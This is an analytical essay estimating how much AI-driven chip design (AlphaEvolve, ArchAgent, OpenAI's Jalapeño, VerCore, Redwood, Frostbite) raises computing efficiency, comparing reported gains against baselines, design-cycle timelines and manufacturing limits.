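Google has measured this kind of dilution in software. Gemini's training uses a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip, to multiply matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large multiplications into pieces that suit the TPU. This made the kernel 23 percent faster on average, but reduced Gemini's total training time by only about 1 percent.

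A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of total training time, the kernel must have accounted for 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5 percent, of the total. Even a kernel that took no time would have given a multiplier of only 1.056. The actual multiplier was 1.010, which is about as much as chips' performance per dollar ordinarily improves in nine days, or as algorithms improve in three days at a threefold improvement a year.

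AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average, a multiplier of 1.007. It had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced it. Google could use both changes on machines it already owned, without waiting for a new chip. A third change made one version of FlashAttention, a kernel used to run AI models, 32 percent faster, but Google has not reported the effect on the total cost of running a model.

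### Whether small gains add up

If every improvement multiplies efficiency by 1 + *g*, the number needed for a tenfold gain is:

*n* = ln(10) / ln(1 + *g*)

At 3 percent each, this comes to about 78 improvements. The last column of the table shows how many would be needed each year to match the 40 percent annual growth in chips' energy efficiency, and so double the pace of progress.

| Gain for the whole chip | Number needed for a factor of ten | Number needed each year to match ordinary progress |
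|---|---|---|
| 0.3 percent | 769 | 113 |
| 1 percent | 232 | 34 |
| 3 percent | 78 | 12 |
| 5 percent | 48 | 7 |

Each of the 78 gains must improve the whole chip's efficiency by 3 percent, and a 23 percent improvement to something with a 5 percent share falls well short of that. The formula also assumes that no gain reduces the value of another, but in practice gains often do.

One reason is that two improvements may remove the same waste. AlphaEvolve and the synthesis software both found the unnecessary bits in the TPU circuit, but Google could save that energy only once. Cache policies overlap too, because they are all designed to avoid the same cache misses, and the best already reach about 90 percent of the highest possible hit rate on SPEC. Gupta and colleagues note that new policies have typically beaten the last winner by 1 to 3 percent, with the margins shrinking. Years of competition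 and 18 days of ArchAgent have produced a policy 8 percent better than LRU.

The cap on a single improvement's multiplier also applies to all the improvements combined. If a fifth of the chip's energy goes to parts that the search cannot improve, the total gain cannot exceed a factor of 5.

A chip's clock speed is limited by its critical path, the route of its slowest signal. Suppose the slowest signal takes 100 picoseconds and the next slowest takes 98. Shortening the first by 10 percent lets the chip run only 2 percent faster, because the second is now the slowest. A faster adder that is not on the critical path would not raise the clock speed.

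In a second ArchAgent experiment, reported in *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) searched for better prefetchers, the circuits that guess which data to fetch early, at three levels of cache. An improvement at one level could cancel a gain at another, so they had to optimise the levels one at a time before tuning them together. The first-level prefetcher also used 31.1 of the 32 kilobytes it was allowed, which left little room to add a new idea without removing an existing one.

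The first stage of the search tried more than 12,000 designs. Its five best ideas raised IPC by 11.0, 10.9, 7.7, 4.6 and 4.5 percent over the designs they modified. If those gains had compounded, the finished three-level prefetcher would have been 45 percent faster than the starting point, but it was only 3.8 percent faster, and 0.3 percent faster than the best human design. The ideas overlapped, since the top two both adjust how far ahead to fetch according to how fast the program is running. Some of the designs they modified were probably also slower than the starting point, so part of the gain on those designs only brought them back to its speed.

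Automated search could still find many more improvements than people do, because it makes small ones worth pursuing. A company wouldn't assign an engineer for several months to a circuit that might save 0.1 percent of a chip's power, but it might use a few days of computing time to search for one. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve cut the work on Gemini's kernel from months of engineering to days of automated experiments. Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent reached its SPEC result three to five times faster than people developed earlier policies.

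The searches are taking less compute. *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs* reports that ArithTreeRL, a successor to PrefixRL, finds better circuits within a few hours. Its adders had up to 26 percent less delay and were up to 30 percent smaller than PrefixRL's. AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger language models, and its 2025 results came from Gemini 2.0, so the same method would probably find more today.

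Low cost also makes it practical to tailor hardware to particular programs. ArchAgent took less than eight days to tune 13 settings of its SPEC policy separately for each program in the benchmark, which raised IPC by another 1.5 percent. Such gains are easier to repeat because the settings can be tuned again for each new workload. However, the chip's designers must make the settings adjustable, and gains on different programs do not multiply together.

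The room for improvement varies greatly between circuits. *EvolVE* (2026), which applies a similar search to Verilog, reports 12 percent less delay for a matrix multiplier and 6 percent less area for a convolution circuit, but at most a 1 percent change for a circuit that people had already designed well. In *Alpha-RTL* (2026), four automated optimisers all failed to improve a simple counter, but the best of them reduced the product of area, delay and power by 37 percent for a small memory buffer.

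Slow testing is likely to limit the number of gains more than a shortage of ideas. A ChampSim simulation can take 12 hours for one core and two to four days for several, so Gonzalez and colleagues left multi-core tests until the last stage of their search. Their prefetcher then performed about 1.5 percent worse than the best human design on multi-core processors. Each simulation runs on a single thread, so adding machines allows more candidates to be tested at once but does not shorten any one simulation.

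## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and the value of a shorter design cycle

AI can also add computing power by shortening chip design, even if the resulting chip is no better. OpenAI says Jalapeño, its first chip, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because OpenAI's own models helped. Other companies consider two years fast. Saving 15 months would give a one-time efficiency gain of at most about 1.5x, and perhaps less than 1.2x. After tape-out, the chip still needs about two years to reach full production.

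### Nine months or sixteen

Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs finished AI models to answer users' requests. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training new models. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip with Broadcom in June and described the nine-month cycle as probably the fastest ever for a high-performance custom chip. OpenAI designed the architecture. Broadcom, which helps other companies turn their designs into working silicon, implemented the chip and supplied networking technology.

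The length of the design cycle depends on where counting begins. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's figure of nine months would put the start in February 2025, so it probably leaves out the months OpenAI spent building a team and deciding what sort of chip to make.

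The usual length of a design cycle is also uncertain. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* says 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out counts as fast for a leading AI chip. "Concept" may be closer to where SemiAnalysis starts counting than to where OpenAI does, in which case Jalapeño saved two to eight months.

### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI's clearest figures are for arithmetic circuits. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a technical report that OpenAI published in November. From early 2025, OpenAI's models proposed changes to the adders, multipliers and other circuits in Jalapeño's two main computing units. One new multiplier used about 15 percent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder was also about 15 percent smaller and no slower.

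Together, the changes cut the area of the standard cells by about 13 percent in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by about 10 percent in the matrix unit. OpenAI confirmed the improvements on finished chips. In August it had given Shan and colleagues a figure of 8 percent for the vector unit, but that may refer to the unit's whole area.

These savings are larger across the whole chip than Nvidia's savings on adders, because matrix and vector units take up much of an AI chip. If these units fill half of Jalapeño's die (an invented share) and shrink by 10 percent, the die needs 5 percent less area for the same work, and the multiplier is 1.053. If the chip's whole cost depended on its area, that would equal less than seven weeks of ordinary progress in performance per dollar. The real gain is smaller because memory and packaging are also part of the cost.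 OpenAI used the saved space for more computing power.

The models also did some of the routine work that takes up most of a chip project's schedule. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, told an industry forum that his engineers run hundreds of AI agents overnight. According to Futurum Group, the agents verify circuits, fix signals that arrive late and look for ways to save chip area. They read the design tools' logs, work out what went wrong and try again with different settings.

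OpenAI has not said how many of the saved months came from using AI models. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the models found optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks to find. But saving weeks on one circuit shortens the project only if other work was waiting for that circuit.

OpenAI's later work with the chip company AMD gives a better idea of the speed-up, because it has a baseline. AMD's engineers had already optimised key blocks of the company's flagship graphics chip. OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's estimate that this was about a year's normal progress in less than five months, which would make this kind of design work more than twice as fast. AMD has put some of the changes into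 a chip recently sent for manufacture.

### The efficiency result

OpenAI presented Jalapeño's first test results at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia systems when each ran at its highest throughput. The test was SemiAnalysis's public InferenceX benchmark, with requests of about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) and answers of about 1,000. The table gives tokens processed per second for each kilowatt of rated chip power.

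| AI model | Jalapeño | Nvidia system | Ratio per watt | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 | 0.77 |

The last column is based on the chips' power ratings, which are 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200's chip and 1,400 for the GB300's. On two of the three models, one Jalapeño does less work than one Nvidia chip, but its power rating is about half as high. That suits OpenAI, whose data centres are limited by power rather than money or floor space, according to Shan and colleagues.

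The highest ratio, 1.9, comes from the comparison with the older Nvidia system, the GB200, which uses Blackwell chips from 2024. At Epoch AI's rate of 40 percent a year, two years of ordinary progress would roughly double efficiency anyway.

OpenAI also reports much larger ratios, up to 104, for throughput at high response speeds. These compare the two systems at the fastest response speed the Nvidia system can reach, where it processes very little per kilowatt. They matter for products that need very quick answers, but most data-centre work doesn't run at those speeds.

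OpenAI labels the DeepSeek and Kimi tests MXFP4, a format that stores each number in about 4 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* says the format may not be precise enough for training, so the ratios apply only to inference. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia's chips. They consider single questions and answers an easier workload than long, multi-step agent sessions, for which OpenAI has not published results.

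### How much of the gain is due to AI

Even by a generous estimate, most of the factor of 1.9 comes from causes other than AI-designed circuits. If every part of Jalapeño had shrunk by 13 percent, and energy use had fallen in proportion, those circuits would account for a factor of 1.15, and the remaining factor would be 1.65.

Much of the rest probably comes from newer manufacturing and memory. Jalapeño is made with TSMC's 3-nanometre N3P process and uses HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Blackwell uses an older process and older memory. Shan and colleagues therefore think Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, is the fairer comparison. Rubin uses the same process and memory generation as Jalapeño, and Nvidia taped it out a month earlier.

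At peak speed, the revised Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per joule. Blackwell Ultra, the chip in the GB300, does about 11 trillion per joule, and Rubin does between 15 and 19 trillion, depending on its power setting. Jalapeño's peak efficiency is thus 1.8 times Blackwell Ultra's but at most 1.26 times Rubin's, and the two are roughly equal when Rubin runs at its most efficient setting.

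Specialisation matters more in real use, where chips spend much of their time and energy moving data. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes how the chip loads a model's parameters once and keeps them in place while the input flows past. Each group of cores also has its own nearby slice of memory. All About Circuits points out that because the chip only has to do inference, its designers didn't need to devote area or power to features for other tasks.

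Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in its best results published by July. Rubin used a shortcut for those results that predicts several tokens at once, which Jalapeño had not yet used. The two chips share a manufacturing process and memory generation, so Jalapeño's lead must come from its design or software. OpenAI's coding system, Codex, wrote much of that software. According to OpenAI, AI-written programs for selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. AI may therefore have improved Jalapeño's efficiency more by writing its software than by helping to design its circuits.

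The fast schedule also has several causes. Futurum Group stresses that Broadcom spent a decade developing packaging methods, partly through its work on Google's TPUs, so Jalapeño's designers could use an existing manufacturing system. But Google also worked with Broadcom, and OpenAI still thinks its own cycle is the fastest on record. Shan and colleagues credit AI along with a large budget, a strong team and pragmatic decisions. OpenAI was also starting from scratch, so it did not have to keep the chip compatible with older software.

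### What a shorter cycle is worth

Designers have to fix a chip's main features early, so a slow project produces a chip based on old knowledge. If the cycle becomes shorter by Δ years, the design can use knowledge that is Δ years fresher. With efficiency doubling every D years, the gain is:

M = 2^(Δ / D)

| Usual cycle | Jalapeño's cycle | Time saved | M if D = 2 years | M if D = 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
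| 24 months | 9 months | 15 months | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 18 months | 9 months | 9 months | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| 24 months | 16 months | 8 months | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| 18 months | 16 months | 2 months | 1.06 | 1.04 |

All of these figures are probably too high, because the formula treats all progress in chips as something designers learn along the way. Much of that progress comes from better manufacturing processes and memory, which suppliers announce years ahead. A team with a two-year cycle can plan for a process that isn't ready yet and still use it at tape-out. Rubin has the same process and memory generation as Jalapeño, so OpenAI's late start gave it no advantage in either.

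AMD's experience gives a rough idea of how much progress comes from design alone. If a block improves by 14 percent in a normal year of work, 15 months of fresher knowledge is worth a factor of 1.18 instead of 1.54. The lower figure may be an underestimate, since it covers improvements to existing circuits but not new ideas about what kind of chip to build.

### When faster design speeds up later progress

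Fresher knowledge gives a one-time gain. If every company cut its design cycle from 24 months to nine, chips would move 15 months ahead and then improve at the same rate as before.

Companies can start designing one chip before finishing the last, so a shorter design cycle doesn't necessarily mean more frequent chips. In August 2026, before OpenAI had deployed the first generation of Jalapeño, it was well into designing the second and had begun to plan a third. A company that wants a new chip every year can run two overlapping two-year projects. Faster design would let it release chips at the same pace with fewer engineers, which would save money.

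A shorter design cycle speeds up progress when each design depends on lessons from the last one. For example, OpenAI's engineers revised Jalapeño after the first version, and Shan and colleagues report that the revision, which was in the factory in August, improves performance per watt by about 25 percent. More revisions like this each year would mean faster growth.

However, a round of learning also includes making and testing the chip. Jalapeño took about six months to come back from the factory, and OpenAI then tested it for three months before publishing results. Shortening the design cycle from 24 months to nine would therefore cut a full round from 33 months to 18, making learning only 1.8 times as fast even though design is 2.7 times as fast. If each round improved efficiency by 25 percent, the shorter cycle would add about 0.1 doublings a year to the usual 0.5, and efficiency would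 double every 1.7 years instead of every 2.

Faster design can also help chips keep up with changes in AI models. A chip built around one kind of model loses much of its value if developers switch to another kind before the chip arrives. OpenAI dealt with this risk differently, by making Jalapeño general enough to run many kinds of model. Shan and colleagues reject the common belief that OpenAI tuned the chip to its own models. Jalapeño's generality makes it less likely to become obsolete, but OpenAI gave up some of the benefit of designing late.

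The second generation will be a better test of AI's effect on the schedule. Futurum Group suggests watching whether it reaches tape-out faster than the first. If it doesn't, Jalapeño's short design cycle may have been due to circumstances OpenAI can't repeat.

### From tape-out to installed compute

Jalapeño's remaining stages will take much longer than its design did. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output late in the year.

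| Stage | Current duration |
|---|---|
| Making and packaging the first chips | about 6 months, from November 2025 to about May 2026 |
| Testing, revision and reliability checks | about 8 months, to January 2027 |
| Production ramp | about 12 months, through 2027 |
| Making each later batch | 12 weeks for logic, 8 weeks for packaging and memory |
| Reaching half of the world's AI computing capacity | about 9 months, if every new chip had the improvement |

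The process takes about 33 months from the start of design in February 2025 to large-scale production in late 2027. With a 24-month design cycle, it would have taken 48 months. Cutting design time by more than 60 percent therefore shortens the wait for most of the chips by slightly less than a third.

Some of these stages can take longer than planned because chip companies compete for the same suppliers. Futurum Group expects packaging to hold back Jalapeño's deployment more than design did, since Google and Meta need the same TSMC packaging lines. Memory is also scarce. Cherney (2026), in *OpenAI unveils custom chip it designed with Broadcom*, reports that the surge in demand has reduced Broadcom's profit margin on custom AI chips. The eight weeks in the table apply only if a company can get the memory. Otherwise, it may have to wait for a new factory, and an advanced chip factory takes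 two to four years to build.

AI already shortens one part of testing. OpenAI used Codex to get three models running well on Jalapeño within two months, though it had not originally planned for them. Engineers can also start this work before the chip arrives, using a simulator whose results are within 5 percent of the real hardware's. Neither tool shortens the time it takes to fabricate a wafer.

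Old chips delay the effect of a new design on total capacity only briefly, because capacity is growing so fast. At the current rate, an improvement made to every new chip would reach half of all capacity after nine months and 90 percent after about two and a half years. Jalapeño will spread more slowly because only OpenAI will use it, and OpenAI will also keep buying Nvidia's chips.

### Would human-level AI speed up the factories?

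An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States has argued that even much better AI would do little to increase chip production. The engineer imagines an AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. In an industry forecast, capacity for making the most advanced chips grows by 14 percent a year. The engineer thinks this AI would raise that growth to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent a year over the next two to three years. After three years, the world would have only 8 to 11 percent more capacity than without the AI.

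One reason is that factories need ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML makes about 65 of its most advanced machines a year, and buyers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Assembly and installation alone take seven to nine months. ASML could plan its work faster with AI, but its suppliers would still have to grind the machines' mirrors and build other parts to extreme precision.

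The other main reason is that engineers must learn from real wafers. A chip goes through hundreds or thousands of manufacturing steps, and a small change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350. Nobody can yet simulate these interactions well enough to skip the trials. AI could analyse each batch of wafers almost instantly, but the next batch would still take months. Leading-edge factories have usually needed one to two years of trials to get most of their chips working. The engineer thinks robots would not help much, because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except maintenance and repairs.

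The engineer calls the 20 to 30 percent increase in the growth rate a guess based on experience. The delays behind the estimate are better established, and they make a sudden jump in production within two or three years unlikely.

Computing power can grow much faster than the number of wafers. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If wafer capacity grows by 14 percent a year, the remaining factor of 2.2 must come from better chips and from AI companies taking a larger share of the wafers. AI could also increase the proportion of chips that work. Raising it from 70 to 90 percent would give 29 percent more working chips from the same wafers, without new machines from ASML.

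Two of these sources are limited because neither AI chips' share of wafers nor the share of chips that work can exceed 100%. Once those gains run out, growth would depend on better chips and new factories. Forethought, too, expects AI to speed up production later than it speeds up software or chip technology. Over a longer period, the engineer's argument is weaker because AI might change manufacturing methods. The engineer would reconsider if simulations could predict, without test wafers, how many chips will work, or if ASML went from making 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years.

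## Redwood, Frostbite and other chips designed by AI agents

In 2026, two start-ups reported that AI agents had done nearly all the design work on a chip after people wrote the specification. Verkor's agent designed VerCore, a small processor core. Architect Labs then reported two chips, Redwood, which runs AI models, and Frostbite, a general-purpose processor. The company says Redwood has 3.4 times the performance per watt of an Nvidia chip, and Frostbite 4.59 times that of an ordinary processor core. These figures are much larger than AlphaChip's, but no factory has made any of the three chips, and Architect Labs compared its designs with modest rivals. Most of the advantage could come from building a more specialised chip, which human engineers can also do.

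### From 219 words to a layout

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, describe how Verkor's agent built VerCore in 12 hours from a document of 219 words. The document asked for a processor that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands that a processor understands), and handles each instruction in five stages, like an assembly line. It set a target of 1.6 GHz and at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and told the agent to aim for the best score on CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark. The agent also had Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. It then went through these steps:

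1. It wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by following sample instructions through the processor one clock cycle at a time.
2. It wrote the RTL one module at a time, with a test for each, and fixed each module until it passed.
3. It ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with Spike's.
4. It read the timing reports and rewrote the logic that was too slow.
5. It produced the layout with open-source tools, and changed the design again if the final timing was poor.

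The third step exposed a serious bug. When a program jumps to a new place, the processor must discard instructions already fetched from the old one, but VerCore executed one of them. The agent found that the third value written didn't match Spike's, searched the recorded signals for the cause and fixed the logic.

VerCore reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target. The agent had built several versions all the way to layout, so it could compare their timing results instead of guessing which would be faster.

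People still had to decide what to build and how to measure success. When Krishna and colleagues left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. It also made mistakes an experienced designer would avoid, such as once treating Verilog like ordinary software and equating fewer dependent lines of code with a shorter critical path. Krishna and colleagues therefore think experienced architects will remain essential, although they expect teams with such agents to tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36.

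Verification often takes more than half of a chip project's budget, so an agent that only wrote RTL would leave most of the work undone. An agent's mistakes are also hardest to catch in verification. If one AI system writes both the design and the tests, it can misread the specification the same way in both, and the tests will pass despite the error. Spike protected VerCore against this because people had written Spike independently.

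Other projects suggest that the method works for more than one simple processor. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's improved agent took about 80 hours to build an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the data that a language model stores while it writes an answer. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing AI agents on evenings and weekends, took a small neural network chip to tape-out in five weeks. The chip went to a community shuttle, a service that puts many small designs on one wafer to share the cost.

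### What Architect Labs built

Redwood is an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices that must run AI models on little power. According to Architect Labs, two human architects wrote the specification and the company's AI system did the rest in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs, firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and kernels. The tests covered more than 95 percent of each block's code and intended functions. After a change to the specification, the system could usually regenerate and recheck the hardware within 48 hours.

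A version called Redwood Nano already runs two families of open language models, Llama and Qwen, on an FPGA (field-programmable gate array). Engineers can rewire an FPGA's circuits after the chip is made. Architect Labs says the first RTL it moved from simulation to the FPGA had no bugs. Running real models is a useful check on the AI-written tests, because a badly wrong circuit would probably produce nonsense.

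Frostbite is a more radical design because the agents also chose the instruction set and the basic way the processor works. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a processor that uses interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph of connected nodes. The processor runs the program by repeatedly rewriting pairs of nodes. No two pairs overlap, so it can rewrite them in any order or all at once and get the same result. In one small example, a search for ways to place five queens on a chessboard takes 3,183 rewrites. The longest chain that must happen in sequence is 262 rewrites, so on average about 12 can happen at the same time.

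Conventional high-performance processors devote area and energy to circuitry that finds instructions that can run in parallel and keeps several cores' copies of the same data consistent. Frostbite needs much less of this circuitry. It consists of small tiles, each with its own memory, and an idle tile takes work from a busy neighbour or powers down. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that nobody had asked the agents for this feature. Architect Labs says the agents started with no assumptions about the architecture, but they read research papers, and interaction nets date from 1990.

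| Design | Reported result | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | CoreMark score of 3,261 | Intel Celeron from 2011 | Simulation and layout, academic 7 nm process |
| Redwood | 3.4 times the performance per watt | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano | FPGA measurements projected to an 8 nm process |
| Frostbite | 4.59 times the performance per watt | Unnamed in-order core | Simulation and layout, 7 nm process |

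### Were the rival chips the best available?

MLSysBook's *Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends asking what a new design is meant to run, what its makers compared it with and what evidence they have. For Redwood and Frostbite, the comparison matters most, because a design can easily beat a weak baseline by a large multiple.

Krishna and colleagues don't claim that VerCore beats current chips. They mention the Celeron only as historical context, and they don't compare VerCore with a human design on the same process. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu reports a slightly faster five-stage core on that process, which an AI agent designed on a single workstation with a consumer subscription. The two cores aren't quite equivalent, because Hsu's implements only the basic instruction set, while VerCore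 also has to multiply. Still, this kind of processor is no longer hard for an AI agent to design.

Architect Labs compares Redwood with a real but weak product, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. It projects 1.75 times the Nano's throughput at 1.9 times lower power. These factors multiply to about 3.3, and the company's figure of 3.4 for performance per watt presumably comes from unrounded numbers. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, notes that Nvidia had announced a successor only days earlier. Nvidia says the new module, due in the first half of 2027, will double the inference performance of the current Nano Super and use 40 percent less power for the same work. If Architect Labs used the Super as its baseline, Redwood would have about 2 times the new module's performance per watt, instead of 3.4 times, and lower throughput.

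Some rivals on sale today may be faster too. Apex Compute, which is developing a competing accelerator, credits two products from Axelera and SiMa.ai with 2.2 and 2.4 times the Orin Nano's throughput. These ratios are only a rough guide, because Apex combined results from tests on different AI models and has an interest in making the Orin Nano look slow. If they are approximately right, Redwood, at a projected 1.75 times, would be slower than both products, though it could still do more work per watt.

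Architect Labs compares Frostbite with a "silicon-proven superscalar CPU" that the company won't name, citing legal reasons, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. A superscalar processor can start more than one instruction per clock cycle, and this one can start two. But it is an in-order design, so it starts instructions in the order they appear in the program. TechSpot likens it to the small cores that phones use for background tasks.

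A simple core can be competitive in performance per watt with larger cores, which gain speed partly by using more power. Fu (2025) found that C910, an out-of-order core, was highly competitive in energy efficiency with CVA6S+, a smaller core that starts up to two instructions at a time, in order. Comparing Frostbite with a server core might therefore not have reduced its advantage much. The bigger problem with the comparison is that several of the test programs, such as matrix multiplication, suit parallel hardware. A graphics processor would be the natural comparison for those programs and would perform much better than a simple core.

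Architect Labs also compared a cluster of four Frostbite tiles with one conventional core. The sizes are reasonable for a comparison, since *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) gives the cluster's area as 0.792 square millimetres and the core's as 0.895. Faisal also reports that Frostbite does 8.77 times as much work per unit of area. These figures imply that the cluster runs the programs about 7.8 times as fast and draws about 1.7 times as much power. Frostbite's advantage therefore comes from finishing much sooner. A test against several small cores running parallel code would show how much of that speedup depends on interaction nets.

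### Projections in place of measurements

None of the three designs has an efficiency figure measured on its own silicon. VerCore's clock rate comes from design software, and the 7-nanometre process VerCore uses is an academic model that no factory runs. Peddie writes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (2026) that Redwood "remains a prototype and a projection".

Engineers can use the FPGA to count how many clock cycles Redwood needs to run a model, and the same logic would need about as many on a custom chip if its memory kept up. But an FPGA's reconfigurable circuits use energy differently from fixed ones, so Architect Labs has to use a power model to estimate how much power an 8-nanometre chip would use. That chip would also run several times faster than the FPGA's 250 MHz. Architect Labs then compares the estimate with measurements of a Jetson, so any loss the power model misses makes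 Redwood look better.

Estimates of this kind often get worse as a design becomes more detailed. Frostbite's estimated clock speed was 800 MHz when software first turned the RTL into gates, but only 500 MHz in the finished layout. The agents had earlier written a 141-page description of the architecture, but Architect Labs deleted it once the agents had produced the first RTL, because many of its numbers were badly wrong. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns* warns against approving a final design based on a quick estimate of average power. Architect Labs says it would need several rounds of tape-out to compare Frostbite's figures with real silicon.

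### Programs the agents had already seen

Frostbite's designers handled the risk of overfitting well. They gave the agents ten programs for tuning the design and kept 15 for the final test. Frostbite achieved 6.02 times the reference core's performance per watt on the tuning programs and 3.83 times on the others. The headline figure of 4.59 is the geometric mean of all 25, including those used for tuning, so 3.83 is the better estimate for a new program.

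Even 3.83 may be too high for everyday use. Architect Labs chose all 25 programs and drew both sets from the same five categories, such as parallel and recursive programs. It also ran three of the programs at a sixty-fourth of their usual size. Small problems are more likely to fit in the memories beside Frostbite's tiles, where data is easy to reach, so a full-sized test could give a different result.

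Redwood has no comparable split between seen and unseen programs. Its designers developed the hardware, firmware and kernels together around the models it would run. Specialised chips are meant to be tuned this way, and a customer who runs only those models would get the full benefit. But a model with a different structure may not get the same 3.4-fold gain.

The agent tuned VerCore on CoreMark, the benchmark used to report its speed. Verkor also acknowledges in *Design Conductor 2.0* that the AI models behind the agent may have been trained on similar open RISC-V cores. That makes the project weaker evidence that agents can design something new, though VerCore's speed is still real. Frostbite is better evidence because few people have ever built hardware for interaction nets.

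### Would the gains carry over to a data centre?

A data-centre chip has to serve many users at once, while Redwood serves one request at a time. A chip serving a single user must read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, but a data-centre chip can use each read for many requests. It therefore already avoids some of the waste in a device like the Jetson. Large models also run across many chips, and a better processor doesn't reduce the energy used by the links between them.

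The multiplier formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a design like Redwood cut the energy used by a data-centre chip's own circuits by a factor of 3.4, or 71 percent, but left memory and links unchanged. If those circuits used half of the chip's energy (an invented share), the multiplier for the chip would be 1.55. With AI chips using 40 percent of the data centre's power, the multiplier for the whole site would be 1.16, equivalent to about five months of ordinary progress. Even this gain assumes that data-centre chips waste as much energy as a Jetson.

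Frostbite would have less effect because AI data centres do most of their work on accelerators. If CPUs used a tenth of the energy, as in the earlier example, and Frostbite cut that by a factor of 3.83, the multiplier would be 1.08. Operators would also have to rewrite their software in Vine, a language that compiles to interaction nets, because Frostbite can't run existing programs. VerCore is too small to matter here. Without its caches, it covers 0.0028 square millimetres, so nearly 300,000 copies would fit in the area of an H100.

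### How a fourfold gain fits with a 6 percent gain

Redwood's 3.4 and AlphaChip's 6.2 percent seem to belong to different worlds, but they have different starting points. The gain over any older chip is the product of two factors:

G = H × A

Here G is the reported gain, H is the gain the best human designers could have made over the same chip for the same task, and A is the factor by which AI multiplies H. Redwood's reported gain is 3.4. If human designers could have built a specialised chip 3.3 times as efficient as the Jetson, A would be only 1.03, about the same as the middle estimate for AlphaChip. If they could have managed only 1.7 times, A would be 2.

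AlphaChip's figure leaves out H because Google compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of its own engineers. Anna Goldie, one of AlphaChip's lead authors, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that Google's TPU team was "kind of angry" when the researchers first showed it estimated wire lengths. The engineers wanted figures for the real wiring, late signals, power and area. An engineer who chose the AI's layout was responsible if it failed, and Goldie says the layout had to be better on every measure.

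AlphaChip also had much less freedom, since it only arranged circuits that people had already designed. Redwood's specification could leave out anything that its AI models didn't need, and Frostbite's agents could abandon the usual instruction set. Whether people or AI agents make them, choices like these can save far more energy than rearranging components.

A company could measure A directly by giving a strong human team the same specification, process and test programs as the agents. OpenAI's work with AMD comes closest to this comparison, because OpenAI's models started from circuits that AMD's engineers had already optimised. The gain of up to 14 percent was larger than AlphaChip's effect on energy, but far below a factor of four.

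### Ricursive's case for custom chips

Even if A is 1, agents could still increase computing power by making specialised chips affordable. This is the main argument of Ricursive Intelligence, which Goldie and AlphaChip's other lead author, Azalia Mirhoseini, founded after leaving Google. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, they say chip design takes so long that AI methods change before the hardware arrives. Faster design would let engineers develop a model and its chip together. Goldie and Mirhoseini want to make the industry "designless", so that any company with a large enough workload could order its own chip without employing hundreds or thousands of designers. Ricursive's first customers would be existing chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD.

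*Redwood* (2026), the paper on Architect Labs' accelerator, gives a related reason. Designers who don't know what a chip will have to run add general-purpose features in case they are needed. These features take up area and use energy, and the chip may still be poorly suited to the next generation of models.

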